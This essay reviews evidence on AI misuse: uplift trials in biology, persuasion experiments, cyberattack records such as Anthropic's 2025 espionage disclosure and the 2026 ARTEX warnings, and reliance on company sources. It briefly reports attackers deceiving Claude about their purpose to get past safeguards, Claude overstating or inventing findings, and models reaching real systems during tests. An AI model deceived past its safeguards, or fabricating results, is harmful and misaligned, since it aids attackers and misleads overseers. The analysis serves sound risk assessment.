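| Panel's forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% | +15.0 points | 2.3 |
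| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points (−9 to +6) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The trial is decent evidence against the absolute improvement that both groups expected, because the interval for the difference excludes a gain of 15 points. It does not rule out the relative improvement they expected, because the interval for the ratio includes both 2.1 and 2.3. Someone who reads only "no significant difference" would miss this.

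The trial lost most of its statistical power because the tasks were much harder than the planners had expected. By my calculation, with five successes in the internet arm, the AI arm would have needed 13 to reach significance on the test that Hong and colleagues used. They estimate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

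The trial can't show whether a doubling from such a low base is worth worrying about, because it didn't measure the baseline success rate for the real task. If many people attempted something dangerous, doubling the success rate would double the number of successes, even if the gain in percentage points were small. But the real task also includes steps that the trial left out, and if a novice's chance of completing every step is close to zero, twice that chance is still close to zero.

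### Why the models did not help more

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on manual skill, which is hard to learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Those with AI came to see it as less useful between the second and eighth weeks, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Another possibility is that the novices used the models badly. They had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image to a model. Beginners may also fail to notice when an answer is wrong. However, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so it is not clear that more use would have helped.

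The models were also at fault. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported a reanalysis of the participants' notebooks and conversations by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND. The paper looked at a choice that participants had to make on a computer before the practical part of one task. Of the 60 people in the AI arm who got that far, the original analysis had counted 56 as choosing correctly, but the paper's count was much lower.

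 Only 29 had in fact used a combination that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 went on to succeed.

That puts success at the practical stage at up to 41%, where the original count implied 21%. Much of the failure that had looked like poor manual skill therefore came from a wrong decision made at the computer. The 41% may overstate how well the whole group would have done, since the people who chose correctly could also have been more capable. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models often gave incorrect advice and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. They expect future trials to find more uplift. That is plausible, but better advice demonstrates only a capability until someone repeats the experiment with people.

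### Trials since February 2026

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) came out in the same month as the Active Site paper and found a much larger effect on tasks that people do entirely at a computer. It reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is for an odds ratio, and 4.16 appears to be one too. Odds compare the chance of a right answer with the chance of a wrong one, so an odds ratio is larger than the ratio of the accuracies. The adjusted accuracies were about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with AI, a ratio of roughly 3.4. That is still a large gain, but the novices with AI got more than four fifths of the answers wrong.

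In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues published a trial that Amazon ran on one of its models before release. The 527 participants had a little relevant education and were spread over the four CBRN domains. Some wrote a hypothetical plan with AI, some with only the internet, and some with the internet before revising it with AI the next day. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant after correction, amounted to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and held for both new and revised plans.

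Only the radiological domain met the standard. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and Gupta and colleagues report that it no longer met the standard when retested. Biology showed the least cause for concern. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 19% of the biological sample, but people with the model did not write materially better plans than people with a search engine. The standard is demanding, so a real but modest gain could easily fall short of it.

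Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller trial with a different baseline, an existing AI model. Twenty novices planned on paper how to reconstruct a virus, ten using Reflection's new model, Beam, and ten using the existing model, Kimi K3. This comparison addresses marginal risk, but it can't show how much either model helps beyond what people can find on the internet. Reflection states that the result is not statistically significant, and with ten people in each group, only a very large difference would have been significant. The company has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

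### Is the evidence of "real-world uplift" mixed?

Bengio and colleagues discuss these studies under a heading that calls the evidence of real-world uplift "mixed". Both "real-world" and "mixed" take some care to interpret.

The first "real-world uplift study" that Bengio and colleagues cite is Anthropic's planning trial, in which paid participants wrote documents for up to two days and nobody acquired anything. They seem to use "real-world" to mean that the study involved people rather than a model answering questions alone. Most readers will take it to mean something that happened outside an experiment, and Bengio and colleagues add in the same sentence that the participants did proxy tasks. "Uplift in experiments with people" would be more accurate.

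"Mixed" was a fair description of the evidence in February 2026, but the null results came mostly from models of 2023 and 2024, while the clearly positive result came from a 2025 model. Uplift that grew as models improved would produce this pattern. Bengio and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say that the earlier studies had quickly become outdated.

The studies also contradict one another less clearly than the word suggests. Anthropic's ratios of 2.53 and 1.70 both fall inside the Active Site trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The two trials measured different things, so this doesn't prove that they agree, but a null result with such a wide interval can't refute a positive one. Amazon's biology result is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's, since novices wrote plans in both trials. However, the trials used different models, scoring and thresholds for a positive finding, and any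 of these could explain the discrepancy.

Later evidence has nevertheless supported "mixed" better than another statement in the same section, that AI can probably give "substantially more" help with weapons development than the internet alone. Bengio and colleagues added that larger studies were needed to confirm this. Larger studies have since confirmed it for answering questions at a computer, but not for laboratory work or for the biological plans in Amazon's study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still describes the laboratory evidence as mixed and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

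Even a clear uplift result would not establish how much the danger had grown. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift. They evidently expected other obstacles to prevent much of the uplift from adding to the risk. Their estimate is a judgement with no outbreak data behind it, but it makes the assumed link between uplift and risk explicit.

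The Active Site randomised controlled trial (RCT) tested models from the summer of 2025 and reported in February 2026, by which time developers had moved on to newer models. In GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, one of the trial's organisers argues that long, rigorous trials don't fit commercial release schedules and proposes running one about every six months alongside them. The organiser sees the main obstacle as a shortage of people who can run such trials, more than the cost.

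### Persuasion in and out of the laboratory

Experiments on persuasion avoid most of the difficulties that biologists face. Weapons treaties don't restrict tests of whether a text changes a volunteer's mind, so these experiments can measure something close to the harmful act itself and include thousands of people.

Bengio and colleagues tabulate several of these experiments. In one, with 8,221 participants, political propaganda written by AI raised agreement with its claims by 21.2 percentage points compared with no propaganda, while real covert propaganda written by humans raised it by 23 points. The AI text had a large effect but no advantage over what propagandists could already produce, so a group that already employs competent writers would gain mainly in speed and cost. An experiment on policy issues with 25,982 participants had a similar result, with 9 points for AI and 8 for humans.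 AI did better in a study of 1,242 people who discussed trivia questions, shifting beliefs by 17 points compared with 9 for human partners.

Bengio and colleagues describe real-world use of AI to influence people as "documented but not yet widespread". AI companies that investigated influence operations found little evidence that people shared the content widely. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classified as AI-generated. This figure could be too low because it leaves out AI-generated content that nobody flagged or recognised as such.

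Laboratory effects will probably be smaller in the field. An experimenter puts the text in front of every participant, but a propagandist has to find an audience, and distribution often costs more than writing. If a campaign reached one person in a hundred, an effect of 21.2 points on those who read it would average about 0.2 points across the whole target population. People outside an experiment also hear competing views, and they have more to lose by changing their minds about something that affects their lives.

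The effect doesn't always shrink. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that consumer complaints written with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation than those written by people. Distribution is hardly a problem for complaints, since someone is guaranteed to read them. In an experiment with 2,190 people, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points, and the effect was still there two months later.

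In biology, AI's effect could be smaller or larger outside the laboratory. An attacker would have to get the equipment and materials that Hong and colleagues provided, and AI might help little with that. But their participants could work only in scheduled sessions for eight weeks, with no study at home and no help from other people. An attacker could take a year, recruit someone with laboratory experience and switch to a better model whenever one came out. The GovAI post acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether trials of this kind overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in real use.

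## Records of actual misuse

Because researchers cannot recruit real attackers for an experiment, evidence of actual misuse comes from records that companies, journalists, officials and victims make for their own purposes. A security firm writes up an attack to protect its customers, and a newspaper covers a fraud because readers will find it interesting. Neither is trying to estimate how often criminals use AI, so anyone who wants such an estimate has to work out what the records omit.

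### Where the records come from

Most public knowledge about AI in cyberattacks comes from threat intelligence, meaning reports by companies and agencies on attackers and their methods. The evidence available to investigators depends on their position. An AI developer can read what a suspicious customer asked its model to do, but may never learn whether the attack worked. A security firm that examines a victim's network can reconstruct the attack, but usually can't tell whether a chatbot wrote the code. Investigators seldom obtain the attacker's own server, but when they do, they may find evidence of both the AI use and the attack.

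Bengio and colleagues draw on many reports of actual misuse in the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Some describe underground markets that sell ready-made AI tools and AI-generated ransomware. Others describe experimental malware that contacts an AI service while it runs. A market listing is good evidence that somebody is selling AI tools to criminals, but not that the tools work. The AI provider can disable the malware by suspending the attacker's account. Reports like these can establish the details of a single case but not how often misuse happens, because investigators publish only some of the cases they find, AI companies have their own reasons to disclose or withhold cases, and nobody knows the total.

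Incident databases try to collect cases from everywhere. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, which editors review. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automatically gathers news articles and groups those that cover the same event. A chart in the 2026 edition shows that the monitor's monthly count of incidents involving AI-generated content has increased significantly since 2021. But the monitor counts only events that the press covered, so it probably misses cases such as a pensioner losing money to a cloned voice. Journalists also became far more interested in AI after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the count would probably have risen even if misuse had stayed level. The databases are most useful for showing that a type of harm exists and for spotting new types early.

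Regulators can require people to report incidents. Japanese companies have three to five days to notify the authorities after discovering a leak of personal data, according to *Double Trouble* (2026), an article by the news site Nippon.com. Such rules capture many cases that no journalist would cover. But the victim of a breach often can't tell whether the attacker used AI, so official figures tend to count all breaches or frauds together, and AI's share is unknown.

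Victim surveys ask a sample of people what has happened to them, including incidents they never reported to the police. Of these sources, only victim surveys can measure prevalence directly. They miss people who don't know they are victims, such as someone whose face appears in a fake video they have never seen.

It is well documented that AI is used for fraud and sexual deepfakes, but not how often. In a survey that Bengio and colleagues cite, 2.2% of over 16,000 people in 10 countries, or about 350 people, said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. If 1% of the sample had said yes by mistake, perhaps thinking of a real photograph, nearly half of those 350 answers would be wrong. The edition also cites a finding that 15% of UK adults report having seen deepfake pornography, but this doesn't show how many people are targeted, since one widely shared video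 can have many viewers. The edition describes individual cases of AI-enabled fraud but gives no comparable survey figure. It notes that people and institutions often hesitate to report such fraud because they are embarrassed or fear further harm.

### Why a count can change when misuse does not

A case gets into the records only if somebody notices the harm, recognises that AI played a part and reports it. Roughly:

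recorded cases = actual cases × share noticed × share recognised as involving AI × share reported

The number of recorded cases can rise even when the number of attacks does not. Suppose there are 1,000 AI-assisted attacks in each of two years. In the first year, victims notice 50% of them, investigators recognise AI in 20% of those, and 50% of the recognised cases get reported, which makes 50 recorded cases. In the second year the shares are 60%, 40% and 55%, which makes 132 recorded cases, more than two and a half times as many.

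Victims don't report every incident. If the share they report were constant, the records would understate the level of misuse but still show the right trend. That share probably isn't constant, since a new legal duty or publicity can make victims more willing to report. Investigators who have just read about AI-assisted attacks are also more likely to look for signs of one, and better security monitoring raises the share of attacks that victims notice.

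Open-weight models, by contrast, can hide misuse from these records. Their developers have published the parameters, so anyone can download and run them. Bengio and colleagues point out that attackers can use these models entirely offline, beyond anyone's oversight. No company then has a log of what the attacker asked, and unless the attacker's software leaves recognisable traces on the victim's network, the attack looks like one made without AI. If attackers moved from commercial chatbots to downloaded models, AI companies would report fewer cases, and a reader who relied on their reports could easily mistake this for a fall in misuse.

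### The intrusion campaign disclosed in November 2025

The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic made public on 13 November 2025 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and later concluded with high confidence that the operators were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. It misrepresented the purpose of the work to get past the model's safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

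Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. It based this on the pace, volume and pattern of the activity it could see. Its full report applies the figure to "tactical" work, but Bengio and colleagues apply it to "the effort involved in an intrusion", which would also include choosing the targets and building the system that directed the model. Suppose the operators spent 500 hours building that system and 40 hours supervising it, and the model did work that would have taken people 300 hours. The model would have done 88% of the work during the attacks (300 of 340 hours), but 36% of the total (300 of 840 hours). These hours are invented, and Anthropic could not have observed most of the real ones.

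Outsiders could check very little, because Anthropic named no victims and published neither the logs nor the calculation behind the 80–90% figure. It also left out indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other organisations can use to search their own networks for the same attacker. Defenders normally expect these in a threat intelligence report, and the security researcher Kevin Beaumont was among those who complained that they were missing.

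Other objections concerned the substance of Anthropic's claim. In *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Goodin of Ars Technica reported doubts that attackers could get so much more out of the models than other users. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group asked why the models would do what these attackers wanted when others got refusals and hallucinations. Critics also pointed to the low success rate and to the attackers' reliance on widely available tools that defenders already knew how to detect. On this view, AI makes hacking more convenient, as earlier software did, without changing what hackers can do.

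Anthropic had already acknowledged in its own report that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and it called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its figure for the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic largely did not meet the request for more evidence. The news site BleepingComputer wrote in *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) that Anthropic had not answered its questions about technical details.

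A year later, the doubts about the model's ability look weaker than the complaint about evidence. Claude models have since broken into real organisations' systems without human guidance during tests that went wrong, so it is plausible that a model did most of the technical work in 2025. The 80–90% figure is also plausible, but it remains unconfirmed because it still rests on one company's reading of its own logs.

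Anthropic could see the campaign only because the operators used its servers. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, the victims would have found an intrusion that used familiar tools, and the case might have entered the records as ordinary espionage.

### The attribution problem

The 2026 edition finds "strong evidence" that attackers use AI but calls the effect on the overall scale and severity of attacks uncertain. This is not entirely consistent with its main text, which states that AI "is contributing to observed increases in attack speed and scale" and that only the exact effect on the frequency of attacks is unknown. The passages could be reconciled if "scale" means the size of a single operation in one and the total volume of attacks in the other. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because threat intelligence seldom indicates how many attacks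 there would have been without AI.

Even an accurate count of AI-assisted attacks can't show whether AI has caused more attacks. Suppose a country suffers 100 attacks a month, 10 of them AI-assisted. A year later it still suffers 100 a month, but 60 are AI-assisted. AI use has grown sixfold, but the attackers may only have changed tools. If the total had risen to 150, AI might have caused all 50 extra attacks or none of them.

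A better design would compare two kinds of attack within one reporting system, one where AI tools help a lot and one where they help little. Suppose recorded attacks of the first kind rise from 100 to 200 a month while those of the second kind rise from 100 to 130. If detection and reporting improved equally for both, those improvements and any general growth in crime would account for 30 of the 100 additional monthly attacks of the first kind. The remaining 70 would be an estimate of AI's effect. The estimate would be too high if attackers had switched from the second kind to the first, and worthless if the two would have diverged even without AI.

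Researchers need to compare the severity of attacks separately from their number. If AI multiplied small, clumsy attacks and left the expensive ones unchanged, the number of attacks would rise much faster than the losses. AI could also make expensive attacks more common without adding many small ones, and losses would then rise faster. To tell which is happening, a researcher would need monthly records of each attack's method and damage, which are much harder to get than a total count.

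### The British, Japanese and American warnings of autumn 2026

Evidence about cyberattacks has grown quickly since the edition's cut-off, and much of the newest comes from public authorities instead of AI developers.

*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a blog post of 24 November by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organisations in several sectors had described incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks", programs in which a language model directs hacking tools. Their makers originally intended them for authorised tests of a client's defences. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that private threat-intelligence companies were also tracking a rise.

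This is strong evidence of use and decent evidence of a trend, although the NCSC gave no figures. The trend is in AI-assisted attacks, which could become more common without a rise in total attacks. The distinction matters because of the NCSC's earlier statements. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* that experts still had not seen exploitation increase in line with the surge in newly found vulnerabilities. Three weeks later, the NCSC said there had been a marked rise since September. Victims may have reported attacks late, or attackers may have switched to AI tools before they began to attack more often.

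The NCSC also credited the frameworks with "an uplift in capability" over human attackers who lack them, because the frameworks work faster, search exhaustively and cost little to run. But it added that none of the weaknesses they exploit are new, and that a typical attacker could already get everything the tools offer. The claimed uplift is therefore in speed and cost, which agrees with the 2026 edition's finding that AI has mostly accelerated or scaled existing methods. The claim is an expert judgement based on casework, not a measurement like those in the uplift studies.

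Martin adds two details that affect how reliable the trend is. Attackers often ran the frameworks on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers, so AI developers would have missed much of this activity. The frameworks are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, but the NCSC warned that future versions may be stealthier. If so, recorded AI-assisted attacks could fall while the real number kept rising.

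The most striking numbers come from Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission, in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*, a summary of recent leaks of personal data through unauthorised access. The daily averages below are calculated from its monthly totals.

| Month in 2026 | Reports | Average per day | Number of people affected still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 11 |
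| June | 185 | 6.2 | 15 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 10 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 57 |
| October (to the 16th) | 830 | 51.9 | 197 |

A fivefold increase in the daily rate between September and October is too large to dismiss as noise. But the table counts reports, and there may be fewer attacks than reports. The Commission notes that when a company has outsourced its data processing, the company and its contractor may both report the same event. *Double Trouble* adds that one attack on a cloud provider can affect many of its corporate customers. A few such attacks in early October could account for hundreds of reports. The reports are also listed by the month the Commission received them, so some of the breaches may have happened earlier.

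The Commission's figures leave out reports that go through other ministries, which excludes most of finance and telecommunications. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) therefore suggests that the actual scale could be larger than the figures show. It also explains that the total of 260 million people affected since April, about twice Japan's population, counts many people more than once.

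The Commission's summary doesn't mention AI. *Double Trouble* makes that link, stating that many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of attackers with AI tools, but it gives no evidence. The Japanese figures therefore show a sharp increase in reported breaches, but not that attackers used AI or that AI caused the increase.

The FBI issued the third warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), on 5 December. It describes AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and law enforcement. In the notice, "super intelligence" means AI and isn't a claim about how capable the tools are. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that a Trump administration executive order requires the term.

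Much of the notice concerns ARTEX, an open-source framework of the kind that the NCSC described. An earlier FBI alert, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), reports that criminals were using it by August. In one case, attackers stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The alert also reports that researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet by early November. That number measures how far the software has spread but isn't a count of attacks, since security staff can use the same software to test their own defences.

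The FBI's evidence of use is better than Anthropic's was in one respect, because the December notice lists internet addresses and other traces that organisations can look for in their own records. One trace is the word "artex" in file names or in the label that a program sends to a website. The FBI warns that attackers may change such labels, and investigators who rely on them will miss attackers who do. The FBI also treats fast decisions and quick changes to failed requests as signs of AI, but conventional automated tools can be fast too, so investigators who rely on speed may count some ordinary attacks as AI-assisted.

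The FBI says much less about trend and cause. It describes a "broader shift" towards largely automated attacks but gives no count of incidents. Skinner notes that it didn't say which agencies the attackers had targeted or who was responsible, and that it announced no arrests. Earlier that week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had said that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The October start date isn't evidence of a surge that month, since the FBI had already traced ARTEX attacks to August.

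The FBI's November alert comes closest to a causal claim, stating that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical skill run complex operations against several targets at once. This is compatible with the NCSC's view that the tools offer nothing new to a typical attacker, because the two statements concern attackers with different levels of skill. The same tool can make a professional only faster and still let a beginner do things that he or she otherwise couldn't. To establish the effect on beginners, investigators would need to know who the attackers were and what they could do before they had the tool.

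The Japanese authorities have published counts but no evidence of AI use. The British and American authorities have published such evidence, but without counts. The timing is similar in all three countries, and attackers were using the tools internationally, so AI more likely than not contributed to the jump in Japan, though how much is unknown. It would help a great deal to know the share of the 830 reports in which investigators found traces of an AI tool, and the share for April under the same checks. A large increase in that share would greatly strengthen the case that AI contributed, but it would not show how many of the attackers would have struck without AI.

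### Has anyone reported a fully autonomous attack?

The 2026 edition stated that nobody had reported a fully autonomous cyberattack. Whether that is still true depends on what counts as an attack and how much human involvement "fully autonomous" allows.

The statement is hard to defend if attacks include accidents such as Anthropic's test incidents. In his September article, Martin writes that models from Google, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer. In most of the cases, the models got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

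For deliberate attacks, the statement still holds in a narrow form. The FBI describes software that covers "multiple phases" of an intrusion, from reconnaissance to the removal of data, and calls the attacks "largely automated". Neither the FBI nor the NCSC describes a case in which criminals' software chose its own victim and completed the attack with no human involvement. But the people involved seem to be doing less. In the 2025 campaign, state-sponsored operators approved the important steps. If the FBI's November alert is right that people with minimal technical skill can now attack several organisations at once, they can hardly be making most of the technical decisions themselves.

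The absence of a reported fully autonomous attack is also weaker evidence than it may appear. A victim who finds an intruder on the network can perhaps tell that software was acting at machine speed, but only the attacker, and the AI provider if there is one, can see whether a person approved each step. Such an attack could already have happened using a downloaded model and been recorded as something else.

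## Evidence supplied by AI companies

Much of the evidence on AI misuse comes from the companies that make the models, because few others can see how criminals use them. Bengio and colleagues therefore mark "industry-affiliated references" with an asterisk. These are sources that a for-profit AI company published, or that have more than half of their authors affiliated with such a company.

### How many sources have an asterisk

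The 2026 edition has 1,451 references, according to *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026). The four sections on malicious use cite 330 of them, and 66 of those have an asterisk.

| Section of the 2026 edition | References with an asterisk | All references | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content and criminal activity | 4 | 54 | 7% |
| Influence and manipulation | 17 | 109 | 16% |
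| Cyberattacks | 32 | 92 | 35% |
| Biological and chemical risks | 18 | 81 | 22% |
| All four, counting shared references once | 66 | 330 | 20% |

The differences mostly reflect who can collect the evidence. A university can survey people about fake intimate images, but it can't watch a hacking group use a chatbot.

These shares are approximate because some of the asterisks look like mistakes. The survey in which 15% of UK adults said they had seen deepfake pornography has an asterisk, although it was run by the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute. Two papers on the protein tools AlphaFold and AlphaMissense have no asterisk, although they were written mainly at Google DeepMind. Security firms such as CrowdStrike and Zscaler count as AI companies, but the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, does not, presumably because it is a non-profit.

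Counting references can also mislead because it gives each one the same weight. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 is one of the 81 references in the biology section, but the section cites it eight times. OpenAI, Anthropic or Google published at least 13 of the 18 marked references in that section. In the cyber section, by contrast, several of the marked references describe defensive products or methods of detecting abuse, so leaving them out would remove little of the section's evidence about attackers.

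### Findings that rest on company sources alone

The 2026 edition states that groups linked to nation-states use AI to improve their cyber operations. It cites four reports for this, all marked with asterisks. Two are by OpenAI, one is by Google and one is by Anthropic. Evidence from three companies with different customers and separate security teams is better than evidence from one, but the statement cites no source from outside the industry.

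Two reassuring findings about influence operations are weakened by their reliance on reports from AI companies. Bengio and colleagues write that investigations by "AI providers" found little evidence that people widely shared the content of these operations, but both reports they cite are by OpenAI. The edition also gives about 1% as the share of misleading content on social media that was AI-generated, but this figure comes from Meta, which was describing its own platforms during the 2024 elections.

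The edition's only biology uplift trial with a substantial effect is Anthropic's trial of its own model. The sentence describing it cites "a recently published real-world uplift study" without naming the company, so readers must notice the asterisk and look up the reference number to learn that the developer tested its own product.

Evidence of demonstrated capability depends less on companies. Although the edition's chart of biology and chemistry benchmarks uses only figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the same section cites two papers without asterisks in which models outperformed experts. One of them reports the virology test on which o3 beat 94% of experts. Anyone who can pay for access can test a released model, so outsiders can check claims about capability much more easily than claims about use.

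The executive summary and the lists of key points contain no reference numbers, so many readers will never see an asterisk. The list of key developments at the front of the edition does attribute the evidence on state-linked attackers to "security analyses by AI companies". On the next page, the executive summary says that such attackers are "actively using" AI, without giving the source. A minister who reads only the summary cannot tell that this finding depends on companies' accounts of their own customers.

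### What an asterisk does not tell the reader

An asterisk doesn't show what method a source used, what its authors had access to, or whether anyone outside the company checked the result. Anthropic's uplift trial, which had a control group, gets the same mark as OpenAI's announcement of a new security product. Some marked sources draw on private logs that nobody else can read, while others report tests that a graduate student could quickly repeat.

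The absence of an asterisk is even easier to misread, since the rule covers publishers and employers but not funders. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that AI papers funded by large technology companies are cited more and are more insular. Such funding doesn't make their results wrong, but an academic paper can have it and still carry no asterisk. For example, an industry consortium helped pay for the Active Site trial, and a later edition that cited the trial would probably leave it unmarked.

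Company data can also appear in the Report without an asterisk. If a government agency repeats a figure from Microsoft and the Report cites the agency, the reference will have no asterisk.

### Information asymmetry

Bengio and colleagues use the term "information asymmetries" for the gap between what developers know about their systems and what everyone else knows. Developers know what data they trained a model on, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. Much of this never becomes public, partly for legitimate reasons such as protecting intellectual property and keeping models secure. Companies have further reasons to withhold evidence of misuse, because logs contain users' private conversations and a full account of how a company catches attackers would help them avoid being caught.

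Outsiders often can't assess how an AI company arrived at a number. Anthropic, for example, never published the calculation behind its estimate that AI did 80–90% of the work in the intrusion it disclosed in November 2025.

Companies also choose which cases to publish. Suppose 300 customers misuse a company's model in a year, and the company detects 60 of them and writes up the 12 most elaborate cases. Readers will see 12 sophisticated operations, all of which the company stopped. Even if every detail in the report is accurate, they can't tell that the company missed the other 240 customers, or that the typical case was a clumsy request for a phishing email.

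Outside replication is rare. Bengio and colleagues blame this partly on cost, since developing a leading model takes hundreds of millions of dollars and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. That explains why nobody can independently rebuild a model, but it is less relevant to misuse because an uplift trial is cheap by comparison. To repeat Anthropic's trial, though, researchers would need the same model with its safeguards removed, which only Anthropic can supply.

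Even when several companies publish figures on what looks like the same subject, they may be measuring different things. The edition's table of cyber threats lists four figures as evidence that the theft of data and credentials is increasing:

- Zscaler reported a 92.7% rise in the volume of data stolen by ten major ransomware families.
- Microsoft reported an 87% rise in ransomware and other destructive attacks.
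- Microsoft also reported a 23% rise in attempts to steal credentials.
- Dragos reported an 87% rise in ransomware attacks on industrial organisations.

The two figures of 87% cover different sets of attacks and victims, so the match is probably a coincidence. Zscaler's figure measures volume, so a few very large thefts could double it. None of the four figures measures the use of AI.

Each developer sees only its own users. If a group wrote its phishing emails with one company's chatbot and its malware with another's, each company would record a fairly minor case and neither would see the whole operation. Adding up the companies' reports would count the group twice.

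### Incentives in both directions

Companies may play down the danger of their products because evidence of harm can bring regulation, lawsuits and lost customers. Bengio and colleagues also point out that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious rival, which gives it a reason to test less thoroughly. These incentives could bias the reassuring findings from OpenAI and Meta about influence operations.

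AI companies can also gain from making the danger look large. A model that can break into a computer network is evidently good at programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for. A detailed account of how a company caught a spy also advertises its vigilance. Security vendors have a simpler interest, because they sell protection against the threats they describe. Of the 14 sources in the edition's table of cyber threats, 11 have asterisks, and six of those come from companies whose main business is security.

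A disclosure can both help and harm the company that makes it. Anthropic's account of the November 2025 intrusion made Claude look powerful and Anthropic look alert, but it also revealed that attackers had got past Claude's safeguards. Discounting all company evidence by the same amount would therefore be a mistake, because the bias does not always run in one direction.

A more useful question is whether the company would have published the opposite result. Anthropic admitted in the same account that Claude had exaggerated its findings and invented some of them. A company that wanted only to advertise its model would have left this out, so the admission is fairly credible. It is much less clear that Meta would have publicised a finding that AI-generated falsehoods were widespread on its platforms. The 1% figure may well be right, but it would be more convincing if Meta had committed to publishing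 the number before knowing it.

### Why excluding company evidence would be worse

A reader who takes these problems seriously might want to ignore every source with an asterisk. That would leave three sources in the edition's table of cyber threats: the World Economic Forum, the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the EU's diplomatic service. Only the EU source is quoted on the use of AI. The rows on data theft and on the development of attacks would have no sources, and the statement about state-linked groups would lose all its references.

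Developers hold the logs, so a reader who excluded their evidence would lose most of the evidence of attackers' AI use that existed in late 2025, and might wrongly conclude that there was little use to worry about.

Company evidence is better graded by the kind of claim it has to support. A few well-described cases are enough to establish that state-linked groups use AI at all, and selective publication hardly matters for this purpose. The claim would be false only if three companies had each independently invented or badly misread their cases. Establishing how common such use is, or whether it is growing, requires knowing how the companies chose their cases, which they don't disclose. The 2026 edition is justified when it uses company reports to show that such use occurs.

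The dependence on company evidence has also lessened since the edition came out. The British and American warnings of autumn 2026 drew on incidents that victims and investigators had seen directly, including attacks with open models that no developer could have logged. They support the companies' claim that attackers use AI, and they came from sources with no AI product to sell.

### "Could not rule out"

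In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards against biological misuse. Bengio and colleagues explain that the developers could not rule out that the models might help novices make weapons. Their 2026 report mentions this in at least six places, including its list of key developments. The press release, which AAP reprinted as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, lists it among the main points.

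OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each flagged models as potentially dangerous, on different grounds, but none announced that it had measured a dangerous amount of uplift. As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as "High capability", its category for models that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while saying that it lacked definitive evidence. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3. Its tests had not definitively shown that the model had reached the relevant threshold, but it could not rule out that further tests would. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early warning alert for one of Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels.

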